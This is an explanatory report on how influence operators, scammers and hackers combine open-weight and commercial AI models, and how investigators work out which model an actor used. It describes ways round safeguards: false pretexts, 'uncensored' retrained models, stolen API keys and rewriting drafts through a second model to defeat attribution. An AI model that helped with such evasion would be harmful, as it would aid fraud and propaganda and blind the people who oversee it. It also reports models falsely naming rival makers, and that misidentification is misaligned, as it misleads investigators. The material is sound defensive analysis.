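# Evidence that influence operators, scammers and hackers combine open-weight and commercial AI models

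## Open-weight models, commercial models and the organisations that report misuse

Since 2023, and in large numbers since February 2024, AI companies, security firms and governments have published accounts of people who used AI models for covert propaganda, fraud and hacking. These accounts are known as threat reports, and the people in them as threat actors, whether they work for a state, a gang or themselves. Some of these actors used several models, and in a few cases they appear to have downloaded one of the models and run it on their own computers.

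A company that runs a model for its customers can review their requests and close their accounts, but no outsider can do either with a model that runs on the user's own machine. If an actor uses both kinds of model, the company has a record of only part of the activity, which limits what investigators can see.

### What model weights are

A language model consists of a large file of numbers and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers are called weights or parameters, and a model has billions of them. Training starts with random values and adjusts them, using a very large amount of text, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training changes the same numbers so that the model follows instructions and refuses some of them. To answer, a computer loads the file and calculates the reply from the weights and the user's text (the prompt), one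 fragment at a time.

Anyone who has the file and strong enough hardware can therefore run the model. Everyone else has to send prompts to someone who has it. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release the files for those models, and "commercial model" here means a closed model like these. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, let anyone download theirs, which makes those models open-weight. The labels are slightly imprecise, since companies also charge for access to open-weight models.

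Refusals come from training, so they are part of a model's weights. Other safeguards run on the servers of whoever operates the model. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the company's use of classifiers, small programs that look for harmful requests and evaluate Claude's replies before or after delivery. It also describes tools that summarise large volumes of conversations so that staff can spot patterns of misuse. These server-side checks need a company between the user and the model.

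### Three hosting arrangements

With a closed model, every prompt passes through the servers of the maker or an authorised reseller, such as Microsoft with OpenAI's models, and that company can log the prompt against an account. The logs sometimes reveal far more than the use of AI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's own control server and an encryption key. Google used them to disrupt the wider campaign.

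The company can also ban the account, though this may not stop the person using it. Some users get around a closed model's safeguards with a false pretext, but they cannot edit its weights or switch off the checks on the server.

For the user, an open-weight model on a company's servers works in much the same way. The host receives the prompts, can log them and can ban the account, but it may not be the company that made the model. Google found malware, which it calls PROMPTSTEAL, that sent requests to one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Hugging Face, a platform that stores and serves models from many makers. When Google found a different piece of malware that called Gemini, it could disable the assets behind it, but it had no such control over Hugging Face.

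A user of a hosted open-weight model cannot alter the copy on the host's servers. But the same weights are available for download, so a user banned by the host can switch to another copy, which is impossible with a closed model.

The third arrangement is self-hosting, in which users run an open-weight model on machines they control. No outside company receives the prompts. Any log is on the user's disk, and investigators will see it only after a seizure, a leak or a mistake. There is no account to ban, and the maker cannot recall downloaded copies. The outer checks are absent unless the user installs them. Further training can also weaken the refusals trained into the model, and people share models altered this way as "uncensored".

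Self-hosting costs money because the largest models need several specialised chips, and only the smaller ones fit on a good desktop computer. Some users rent the hardware from a provider, which knows who pays and can cut off the machine but does not usually see the prompts.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can hold the prompt log | Who can ban the user | Can the user remove safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
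| Closed model on its maker's service | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | The maker or an authorised reseller | The same company | No |
| Open-weight model on a company's servers | DeepSeek's own service; Qwen through Hugging Face | The host | The host | Not in the hosted copy, but the user can download and alter another |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machines | A downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen model | Only the user | Nobody | Yes |

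It is easy to confuse "open-weight", which describes what the developer released, with "self-hosted", which describes where the model runs. Someone who types into DeepSeek's own app uses an open-weight model, but DeepSeek receives every word and can keep it. If they download the same weights and run them on their own hardware, DeepSeek receives none of their text. The phrase "used DeepSeek" in a threat report therefore doesn't show whether a log exists or who might have it. Careful reports add where the model ran, with a phrase such as "locally deployed".

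### Hand-off, switch and side-by-side use

"Using several models" covers at least three different practices. An invented gardening club will do to illustrate them.

In a **hand-off**, one model's output becomes input or raw material for another. The club's secretary asks ChatGPT to describe a flowerbed in June, then pastes the description into an image model on her laptop to make the poster for the summer fair.

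In a **switch**, an actor stops using one model for a task and starts using another. For example, the club uses Claude to translate its newsletter into Welsh until the secretary cancels the subscription, and then uses a Qwen model on the club's computer instead.

In **side-by-side use**, different models do different jobs in the same operation. For example, a gardening club might use Gemini to answer members' questions about pruning and a model on its own computer to sort photographs, with neither model receiving anything from the other.

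Each of the three requires different evidence. Showing a hand-off requires connecting one model's output to the other's input, ideally by finding the same text in both places. Showing a switch requires evidence that the operation stopped using the first model as well as evidence that it used the second, and the company that ran the first model can't tell a customer who switched from one who gave up. Showing side-by-side use requires only a reliable link between both models and one operation. An operation can also fit more than one description. If the secretary started feeding the sorted photographs to Gemini for captions, the club would have a hand-off as well.

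### Who publishes threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are the main providers that publish reports on misuse, and they draw on users' prompts, which nobody else has. Microsoft and Google also run large security businesses that track hacking groups across the internet. In early 2024, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 state actors.

Security firms mostly start with the malware or phishing email that reached a victim. Volexity and Proofpoint, for example, each published research on a phishing group whose activity overlapped with that of ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned. Academic labs and other independent researchers work largely from public material such as posts, websites and leaked files. Government agencies respond to incidents, and some can seize evidence or compel others to hand it over. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA,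 reported the malware it calls LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL.

The providers have an interest in how these cases are presented. Each report also advertises the company's vigilance, and OpenAI openly uses its reports to argue for what it calls democratic AI. Their evidence is still worth using, and is often the only evidence available, but these interests are a reason to separate what a company observed in its logs from the lesson it draws.

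### Provider reporting, 2023 to 2026

There is little evidence from 2023. OpenAI dates its public threat reporting from February 2024, and the 2023 activity that providers later disclosed looks like people trying out a new tool. Salmon Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-affiliated hacking group, spent 2023 asking language models about intelligence agencies, notable individuals and other threat actors, much as one would use a search engine. Microsoft called this use exploratory. The providers' logs could not have contained cases involving downloaded models, so the absence of such cases in 2023 is very weak evidence that there were none.

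Regular reporting began on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Both covered the same five groups, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft started from the infrastructure of groups it already tracked and passed its findings to OpenAI, which terminated the accounts it identified. The groups mostly wanted translation, background research and help with basic code. OpenAI judged that its models gave them "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks.

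Neither company described an actor combining models. Microsoft did limit its claim about large language models (LLMs), saying it had found no significant attacks "employing the LLMs we monitor closely". It also promised to notify other providers whenever it caught a threat actor using their AI. Such notifications can help to piece together an operation spread over two companies' services, but there is no provider to notify when an actor uses a self-hosted model.

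On 30 May 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, a report on campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. It described five such operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, all of which mixed AI text with older material such as hand-written posts and copied memes. OpenAI conceded that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. In *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024), OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year.

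Other providers joined in reporting misuse in 2025. Google published an analysis of the misuse of Gemini in January and an update in November. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November, and committed in the August report (Anthropic, 2025) to keep publishing regularly. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) called the company "only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed the Google and Anthropic reports for giving a fuller picture.

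Companies published more reports in 2026. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), from March, followed up the 2024 disclosure. Microsoft still found that most malicious use centred on producing text, code or media, with people in charge of targets and deployment, but it had begun to see early experiments with agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. OpenAI released narrower reports on one or two operations each, including *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* in October.

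### OpenAI's general statements on multiple models

The idea that actors combine models entered this reporting gradually. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* noted that actors apparently from China had used, or tried to use, OpenAI's models and those of "another U.S. AI lab". The remark concerned particular cases, and both companies were American.

The edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* published on 7 October 2025 lists "usage of multiple models" among the main trends. OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly disrupting actors "who appeared to be using multiple AI models to achieve their aims". By then the company had reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, but it did not say how many of them appeared to use multiple models, so "increasingly" is an investigator's impression rather than a measured rate.

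OpenAI gave three examples. A likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT how they might use DeepSeek for automation. An influence operation that Anthropic had exposed was linked to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

These cases support the claim that actors look beyond one provider, but they are much weaker evidence that actors combine open-weight and commercial models. The Russian case would be a hand-off, but OpenAI saw only the first half. In the Chinese case, OpenAI could not confirm whether the actors went ahead with the automation or, if they did, which model they used. The Anthropic case involves two closed models, and the link alone is not enough to tell whether the actor switched from one to the other or used both at the same time.

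Press coverage made firmer claims than the report. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* said that the actors typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out their schemes with other models. The article also quoted a more cautious remark by Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, who told reporters that the multi-model approach gives investigators "just a glimpse" of how actors use a specific model.

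OpenAI restated the point on 25 February 2026 in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), writing that threat activity is "not always limited to one AI model" and that actors may use different models at various points in their work. The accompanying announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), repeated this word for word. The claim is weaker than October's because it drops the word "increasingly", but the case behind it is more relevant here. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had described operations that relied partly on locally deployed models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI knew of those models because the user wrote about them in ChatGPT.

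Four months later, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, likely from China, that had used ChatGPT to produce posts attacking American technology policy. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators disguised their location to use an American model, even though they could have downloaded a Chinese one. OpenAI referred back to the locally deployed models in its February report and wrote that it could not determine why these operators had chosen ChatGPT.

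## How investigators establish which models an actor used

For the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, OpenAI had its own logs of the ChatGPT use but only the user's statements about using DeepSeek and Qwen. Many cases of combined use have good evidence for one model and weaker evidence for the other, so the evidence for each model needs its own assessment.

### Three grades of evidence

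A **direct trace** is evidence of the model itself in use, such as a provider's log, a configuration file that names the model, or code that calls the model's API (the interface through which software sends it requests). An **indirect trace** is evidence from which investigators infer which model the actor used, usually the style or wording of the output. An **actor's statement** is what the actor wrote about using a model, or planning to, when investigators have recovered nothing from that model.

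The grades concern only which model the actor used. A direct trace can leave the actor's identity unknown. An actor's statement can be true, and people planning a phishing campaign in a chat they believe is private have little reason to lie about their tools. But they may not carry out their plans, and an employee describing a project to a boss may exaggerate.

Evidence reaches investigators through nine main channels.

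| Channel | What the investigator holds | Usual grade |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's account logs | Prompts, replies and account details | Direct, for that provider's model only |
| Prompts that mention another model or suit only another model | The user's words, in the first provider's log | Actor's statement |
| Slips in published text | A post in which a bot names its maker, or a stray refusal | Indirect |
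| Model names and API addresses in malware | The program | Direct |
| Attackers' servers left open to the internet | Configuration files, scripts, sometimes model weights | Direct |
| Prompt logs on attackers' computers | Saved sessions with one or more models | Direct |
| Leaked documents and government intelligence | Memos, proposals, or an agency's findings | Actor's statement for memos; otherwise it depends on what the agency releases |
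| Two companies matching the same actor | Two logs and something that links them | Direct for both models, if the match is right |
| Attribution software | A score for a text or an image | Indirect |

### Provider logs

Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Investigators then review what the account did, often in great detail. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched 13,873 actions by 832 banned Claude accounts to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Investigators don't have to infer that an actor used the provider's own model, because the provider ran it.

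Logs show which account was used, but the account may not belong to the person using it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, who stole a victim's AI API keys (the passwords that let software use a model). They used one of the keys to run further attacks for about three weeks, so an investigator who looked up the key's owner would have found the victim instead of the attackers.

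Logs also cover only what actors do on the platform. Guru and colleagues found that only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Some of the remaining actors may have done this by hand or with another model, and some may never have broken in at all, but Claude's logs would look the same in each case. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which leaves out users who revealed little.

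### What users write about other models

The same logs sometimes contain the only evidence of a second model. A user may ask for help with a rival's API, describe a system that already runs elsewhere, or request prompts that only make sense for a video generator. The Russian operators who had ChatGPT write video prompts later published videos that matched them. They had evidently used a video generator, but OpenAI could not tell which one.

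The activity of a phishing group that Volexity calls UTA0388 overlapped with that of banned ChatGPT accounts. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. In the logs, the operators ask ChatGPT for phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese and for help with malware. The logs are a direct trace of ChatGPT use, and the shared address links that use fairly well to the group.

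For DeepSeek, the same logs contain only questions about automation. The operators seem to have planned a system that would read web pages, list targets and write something likely to interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm that they built it, so the only evidence about DeepSeek in this case is an actor's statement about a plan.

A DeepSeek log under the same email address, or a script on the group's server that called DeepSeek, would raise that grade to direct. A phishing email that seemed to be in DeepSeek's style would raise it only to indirect. The current evidence supports the claim that a group using ChatGPT considered DeepSeek, but not the claim that it combined the two.

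### Malware, open servers and attackers' computers

Some malware calls a model while it runs, and analysts who take the program apart can read the model's name and the address that receives the requests. PROMPTSTEAL, for example, contained a Qwen model's name and a Hugging Face address for reaching it. If the address belongs to a known host, that company may have logged the requests, and if it belongs to the actor's own server, the model is probably self-hosted.

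Code can still mislead. A sample may be a prototype that never reached a victim, or the address it contacts may be a relay that forwards requests to another company. The request format is weak evidence of the provider, because many companies have adopted OpenAI's. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026), a study of how models describe themselves, accessed 16 models from 13 companies through a single interface that used OpenAI's format. An analyst who saw only the request format might have attributed all 16 to OpenAI. The model that malware calls may also differ from the one that helped write it.

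Attackers sometimes leave their own servers open to the internet by mistake. These servers may hold configuration files, scripts, stolen data or a copy of a model, so they are one of the few places where outsiders can find direct traces of self-hosting. But a folder of weights shows only that someone downloaded them, and a script that lists five models may have been copied from a public project by an attacker who used only one of them. Saved outputs or request logs would be much better evidence that a particular model ran.

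Investigators get the fullest view of an attacker's use of several models from the attacker's own computer. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave a log of the user's prompts there. Biasini and colleagues (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, collected many of these logs for Talos, Cisco's security research group. In one case, the logs recorded an actor's switch from a censored model to an uncensored version, which completed the task without question.

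These logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so cautious actors are probably missing. Actors can also edit or delete files on their own disks, but not a provider's records. Knowing which tool an actor used may not reveal the model, since Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies.

### Leaks, government intelligence and matches between companies

Leaked files include raw logs, which can be direct traces, and proposals and sales presentations, which are actors' statements written to impress somebody. In OpenAI's October 2025 report, for example, a user who was probably connected to a Chinese government entity asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to flag the movements of Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any government body had used such a system.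 If the finished proposal had leaked by itself, readers might easily have mistaken it for a description of a working product.

Government agencies can seize servers, intercept messages and compel companies to hand over records, so they may hold direct traces of an actor's models that nobody else can get. They often publish their conclusions without the evidence to protect their sources. Readers then can't tell whether a claim such as "the group runs its own model" is based on a seized hard disk or an informant's remark, so they must rely on the agency's reputation.

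When two companies recognise the same actor, each can contribute a direct trace. OpenAI, for example, matched an actor in its records to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. The strength of such a match depends on what links the two sets of records. A shared email address or server is strong evidence, while language, working hours and favourite subjects are weaker because thousands of people share them. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose time zones and themes also fitted the security industry's picture of North Korean hackers. The cluster overlapped with a campaign described by the firm Trellix, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently.

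A shared method is moderate evidence that two reports describe the same actor, since other groups can copy a technique, particularly after someone has published it. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a Russian-speaking actor who redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to plant malware, and it cites a Microsoft report from July on the same technique. Even a sound match may show only that one contractor used both models, perhaps for different clients or a year apart. This channel also does not cover self-hosted models.

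### Bots that name their maker

A social media account sometimes tells another user it is an AI made by a particular company, or posts a model's refusal instead of the content its operator wanted. Anyone can see these slips without a provider's help. Unless it is a joke or a forgery, such a post is good evidence that a language model wrote the text, but much weaker evidence of which model.

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. Only 8% of the 250 answers gave the exact model, and 25.2% named the wrong company. The rest had the company or model family right but not the exact model. An investigator relying on these answers would therefore have identified the right company about three times in four.

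Certain models account for most of the errors, though, and they repeat them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, in all ten of its answers, and Claude-Sonnet-5 identified itself as GPT-5 in all ten of its answers. Repeating the question would only have made these wrong answers look more reliable. DeepSeek's error is especially misleading in cases that mix open-weight and commercial models, because investigators could conclude that a bot running on a downloaded copy was using OpenAI's service. Operators can also instruct a bot to give any name.

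One likely cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one. If the training text includes sentences such as "I am Claude", the new model may learn to produce them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, among the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of copying its models. But a model can also pick up a rival's name without any deliberate copying, because the web is full of chatbot text, and this may better explain Claude-Sonnet-5.

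Krishna and Jain pressed models harder, using 12 indirect questions and up to three more after evasive answers. One question asks how a museum's recording about the model would complete the words "This creation was developed by". Under this pressure, the share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82% across the 16 models, and the false answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Because the questions invite role-play and another AI model judged the answers, 82% is not a fair estimate for ordinary conversation.

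The same study found that the rate differed greatly between versions of a model. It was 61% for Kimi-K2.5 and 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and it fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. An investigator would need to know the exact version to judge how far to trust the answer, but the version is part of what the investigator is trying to find out.

Some models identify themselves much more reliably. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly named their family in 314 of 320 trials, although none gave its exact name. Models that misidentify themselves mostly name the big American companies, so a bot's claim to be Qwen is probably somewhat better evidence than a claim to be ChatGPT. In Yan and colleagues' test, 39 of 40 answers from four Qwen models were simply "Qwen".

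An investigator learns less from a stray refusal that names no company. It is weak evidence against an uncensored model, which would rarely refuse. Operations that use uncensored models will therefore leave fewer refusals to find, so a collection of refusals will tend to over-represent models with their safeguards intact.

A bot's answers to simple preference questions can identify its model better than asking its name. When Yan and colleagues asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red in all 20 trials and Claude-Sonnet-5 chose blue in all 20. With ten multiple-choice questions of this sort, the researchers picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of tests. They designed the method to show how a website could identify the model behind a visiting AI agent, but an investigator could use it on any bot that answers the questions. The method requires reference answers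 from the candidate models, doesn't work on posts that are already online, and would still provide only indirect evidence.

### Software that guesses the source of a text or image

Investigators can use software to compare published material with known output from various models. Three studies tested such software under easy and difficult conditions. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model separately to text from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then checked which adaptation best predicted the words of a new passage. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) trained software to tell seven models apart by the words in passages about financial risk. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on images from 31 generators, 17 open and 14 commercial.

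| Test | Condition | Correct source |
|---|---|---|
| Text, five model families (Ko and colleagues) | Familiar subjects and model versions | 99.7% |
| | New subjects | 98.0% |
| | Newer model versions | 84.3% |
| | New subjects and newer versions | 74.3% |
| Text, seven models (Armstrong) | Original passages | 98.7% |
| | Translated and translated back | 96.7% |
| | Paraphrased by a different model | 53.1% |
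| | Rewritten in another style | 29.0% |
| Images, 31 generators (Mou and colleagues, average of 13 methods) | Clean images | 90.4% |
| | Shrunk, compressed or blurred | 47.3% |
| | Clean images of new subjects | 45.6% |
| | New subjects, also degraded | 24.2% |

The near-perfect scores come from laboratory tests where the software had already been given text by the same models on the same topics. Real cases are more like the lower rows. Ko and colleagues' 74.3% is 9 points above the best rival method and far above the 20% expected from guessing among five model families, but about one answer in four is still wrong. Ko and colleagues also assumed that the true source was one of the five.

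Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can also mislead investigators. Ko and colleagues ran their software on six models trained on the output of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and in every case it attributed most of the texts to the model that had supplied the training data. Two of the six were built on the open-weight models Qwen and Llama, and the software attributed most of their texts to GPT. The researchers then tested widely used models whose makers have reported no such training. The software matched 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. It could choose GPT, Claude or Gemini, or reject all three. It rejected all three for 68.2% of Falcon3's texts, but almost never for DeepSeek's or Kimi's. If an investigator used it on propaganda from a self-hosted DeepSeek model, it would probably attribute the text to OpenAI's GPT.

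An actor who passes one model's draft to another for rewriting does what Armstrong did in the paraphrase test, where the software's accuracy fell to 53.1%. Combining models can therefore remove the evidence of the first one. Letting the software decline to answer did not always help, since it still named a single wrong model for 41% of passages rewritten in another style. Adding rewritten examples to its training data brought accuracy back above 99%, but only for the kinds of rewriting in those examples.

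Telling AI text from human text held up much better, with near-perfect separation after every rewrite. But Armstrong's human texts all came from company filings, so the result may not carry over to social media posts. Actors have also begun to hide signs of AI writing. One scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which online discussions had treated as such a sign.

The most confident-sounding claim of this kind is about images. According to WIRED's *A pro-Russia disinformation campaign is using free AI tools* (2025), researchers ran fake pictures from a campaign called Operation Overload through a tool named SightEngine, which gave a 99% likelihood that a number of them came from Flux, an image generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. That figure is the tool's score for those pictures, not a measured success rate on images taken from social media, which often shrinks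 and compresses them.

Mou and colleagues did not test SightEngine, so it may do better or worse than the methods they tested. Their best method on degraded images still averaged 90.0%, so good software can cope with compression. But the same method scored only 31.5% when the degraded images also showed unfamiliar subjects. The Overload pictures showed migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, and a tool trained on other scenes might do poorly on them. The match to Flux is reasonable indirect evidence, especially if several pictures gave the same result. Even a correct match doesn't establish where the model ran, because people can download at least one version of Flux for free or use Flux through a website.

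## Influence campaigns that passed work from one model to another

Influence campaigns publish pictures, voices and video as well as text. The model that writes the text often can't make the rest, so hand-offs between models should be fairly common. The best-documented one is from a Russian campaign called Stop News, whose operators used ChatGPT to write prompts for a video generator.

### Stop News

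The campaign first appears in OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). Following a lead from Meta, OpenAI found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, originating in Russia, that were used to write articles and comments in English, French and Russian. The articles appeared on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK, two of which used the brand "newstop". The accounts were also used to write promotional text for businesses around St Petersburg, which is consistent with a marketing company running the operation.

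The operators were already using images from two generations of AI. They illustrated their articles with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and many of their social media accounts had profile pictures that apparently came from generative adversarial networks, an older technique. Anyone can download faces already generated this way, so the operators may never have run one of these networks themselves.

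OpenAI banned the accounts, and the operators came back with new ones. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the operators were now using ChatGPT to prepare short news-style videos. Typically, they pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a video script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags to help people find the video.

| Step | Who or what did it | Where the evidence comes from |
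|---|---|---|
| Write a script in Russian | ChatGPT | OpenAI's logs |
| Split the script into two-sentence snippets | The operators | OpenAI's logs |
| Write a video prompt for each snippet | ChatGPT | OpenAI's logs |
| Translate the whole script into French | ChatGPT | OpenAI's logs |
| Turn the prompts into video | An unidentified generator | The published video |
| Add French speech and captions | Unknown | The published video |

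The evidence of ChatGPT use is direct. For the video generator, OpenAI had prompts that seemed meant for another model and a finished TikTok video praising Russia's Africa Corps, with scenes that matched those prompts. The match is good evidence that work passed from one model to another, but it doesn't identify the generator.

One caption also misspells "ses" (its) as "ces" (these); the two words sound alike in French. ChatGPT's translation had the right word, so OpenAI concluded that the caption was transcribed from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. The French text had therefore gone from ChatGPT into speech and back into writing, and software may have done both conversions.

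Other ChatGPT scripts ended up in videos with an AI-generated newsreader, whose appearance changed between January and June 2025. The newsreader did not appear to come from OpenAI's models either. The operators could have got the newsreader, the voice and the scenes from one outside service or from several.

In the Stop News campaign, OpenAI found "efforts by this actor to use other companies' AI tools". Those tools may or may not have included open-weight models, since a downloaded model is also another company's tool. There is good evidence that Stop News passed work from a commercial model to another tool, but that tool could have been closed or downloadable, because both kinds of video generator existed in 2025.

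By contrast, the campaign's operators seem to have mostly given up AI-generated still images rather than moved that work to a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI saw them generate far fewer images than in 2024. It also quotes a finding by VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, that the campaign's use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since the Meta and OpenAI reports. VIGINUM observed the campaign from outside, so it should still have seen the images if the operators had simply switched generators.

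The more complicated production did not attract a large audience. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The YouTube and TikTok channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. The 56 TikTok videos drew between 87 and 63,300 views each and an average of 105 likes. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that people had re-shared them or that the media had cited them.

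OpenAI also lowered its rating of the campaign's impact from Category 3 to Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads from 1 to 6. Category 2 means activity on several platforms without significant spread to real communities. The earlier rating had relied largely on "information partnerships" that the UK-facing websites seemed to have with local organisations, including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire. VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add material without the administrators' knowledge. The lower rating therefore corrects a misreading of the 2024 evidence, and is little help in judging whether combining AI tools made the campaign more effective. The viewing figures are better evidence of that, but they can't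 settle the question without a comparable set of videos made with one tool.

### A2Z and the influence-for-hire service on Claude

OpenAI's 2024 report also described an operation that the company named A2Z because it often praised Azerbaijan. A2Z used OpenAI's API to run fake personas on X and Facebook in about a dozen languages. OpenAI thought it might be a commercial operation because it covered a wide range of topics.

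In spring 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned an actor running "influence-as-a-service" for clients in several countries. The actor used Claude to write replies and to decide whether each fake account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The Hacker News (2025), citing Anthropic's full report, described at least four distinct campaigns and an instruction to answer accusations of being a bot with humour and sarcasm.

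Anthropic's summary did not mention A2Z. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the operation "was linked to the same actor" and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting. OpenAI did not explain the basis for the link, but readers can compare the two companies' accounts.

| | What OpenAI saw | What Anthropic saw |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | About 150 on X and Facebook, with others suspected | More than 100 on X and Facebook |
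| Work given to the model | Biographies, analysis of posts, drafting and proofreading of replies | Personas, replies, decisions about when to engage |
| Pictures | Made with OpenAI's models | Made with other tools, from prompts that Claude wrote |
| Themes | Azerbaijan, the United Arab Emirates as a place to invest, energy for Europe, European and US politics | The Emirates as a place for business, European energy security, Iranian cultural identity, politics in Kenya, Albanian figures |
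| Reach | At most 222 followers for any X account found | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral |

The overlap is considerable, especially the promotion of the Emirates on the same two platforms, but by itself it is only moderate evidence of a link, because a second firm could easily have had similar clients. Neither Anthropic's summary nor The Hacker News mentions Azerbaijan, the theme that gave A2Z its name. OpenAI may have matched account details or infrastructure that it chose not to publish. Its claim of a link is credible, but outsiders can't verify it.

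If the match is right, there is direct evidence that the operation used both models, which is stronger than any of the evidence in the Stop News case. The timing also suggests that the operation switched models. OpenAI cut it off in early June 2024, and the social media accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting through the elections in the EU, the UK and France. Some resumed in late August. A few of the new posts showed signs of AI writing, but OpenAI's models had not produced them.

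The long silence suggests that the operators had no replacement ready. They might have been using Claude by August, but neither company has said when the Claude activity began or which model wrote those posts. They could just as well have used a downloaded model, since OpenAI could rule out only its own. The match links two commercial models and isn't evidence for or against the use of an open-weight one, though it does mean two reports may describe the same actor.

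In the Claude operation, Claude wrote prompts for image-generation tools and then evaluated the results. When the actor used OpenAI's models, one company could supply both text and images. Claude had no image generator in 2025, so an operator who relied on it for text needed another tool for images.

Anthropic was better placed to see the exchange than OpenAI was with Stop News. The actor had to send images back for Claude to evaluate, so Anthropic's logs should contain material from both ends. The Hacker News describes the image generators only as "two popular image-generation tools", which could be closed or open-weight, since Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known generators, is available for download. The hand-off is well established, but readers outside Anthropic don't know which models received the work.

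### Operation Overload and the Flux images

Operation Overload is the only campaign in this group in which researchers named a model that may have been open-weight. This pro-Russian campaign impersonates news organisations, then emails journalists and fact-checkers to ask them to verify its fakes. Recorded Future (2024) traced its other name, Matryoshka, to work by Agence France-Presse and the research collective antibot4navalny. By June 2024, the Finnish software company CheckFirst had identified more than 800 target organisations.

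CheckFirst and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit that tracks disinformation, published their third report on the campaign in 2025. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes a surge in the volume and complexity of false content, which used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. WIRED's *A pro-Russia disinformation campaign is using free AI tools* reports that the researchers counted 587 unique pieces of content between September 2024 and May 2025, most of them made with AI, compared with 230 in the year to June 2024.

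Aleksandra Atanasova of Reset Tech told WIRED that the campaign seemed to use publicly available voice and image generators rather than custom tools. The researchers could narrow down only one of them, to Flux. They relied on the 99% score from the detection tool SightEngine and on their own test, in which they gave Flux prompts with phrases such as "angry Muslim men" and it produced pictures that closely resembled the campaign's.

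The imitation shows that Flux could have made such pictures, but another generator might have made them too. To test this, the researchers would have needed to give the same prompts to several generators and see whether Flux came closest, and WIRED's account describes no such comparison. The attribution to Flux therefore rests mostly on SightEngine's score, which is indirect evidence from a kind of software that can fail on unfamiliar or compressed pictures. Detectors make mistakes even at the easier task of separating photographs from AI images. When NewsGuard ran 15 authentic news photographs through five detectors, including SightEngine, in spring 2026, the tools as a group wrongly called them AI-generated 13.33% of the time.

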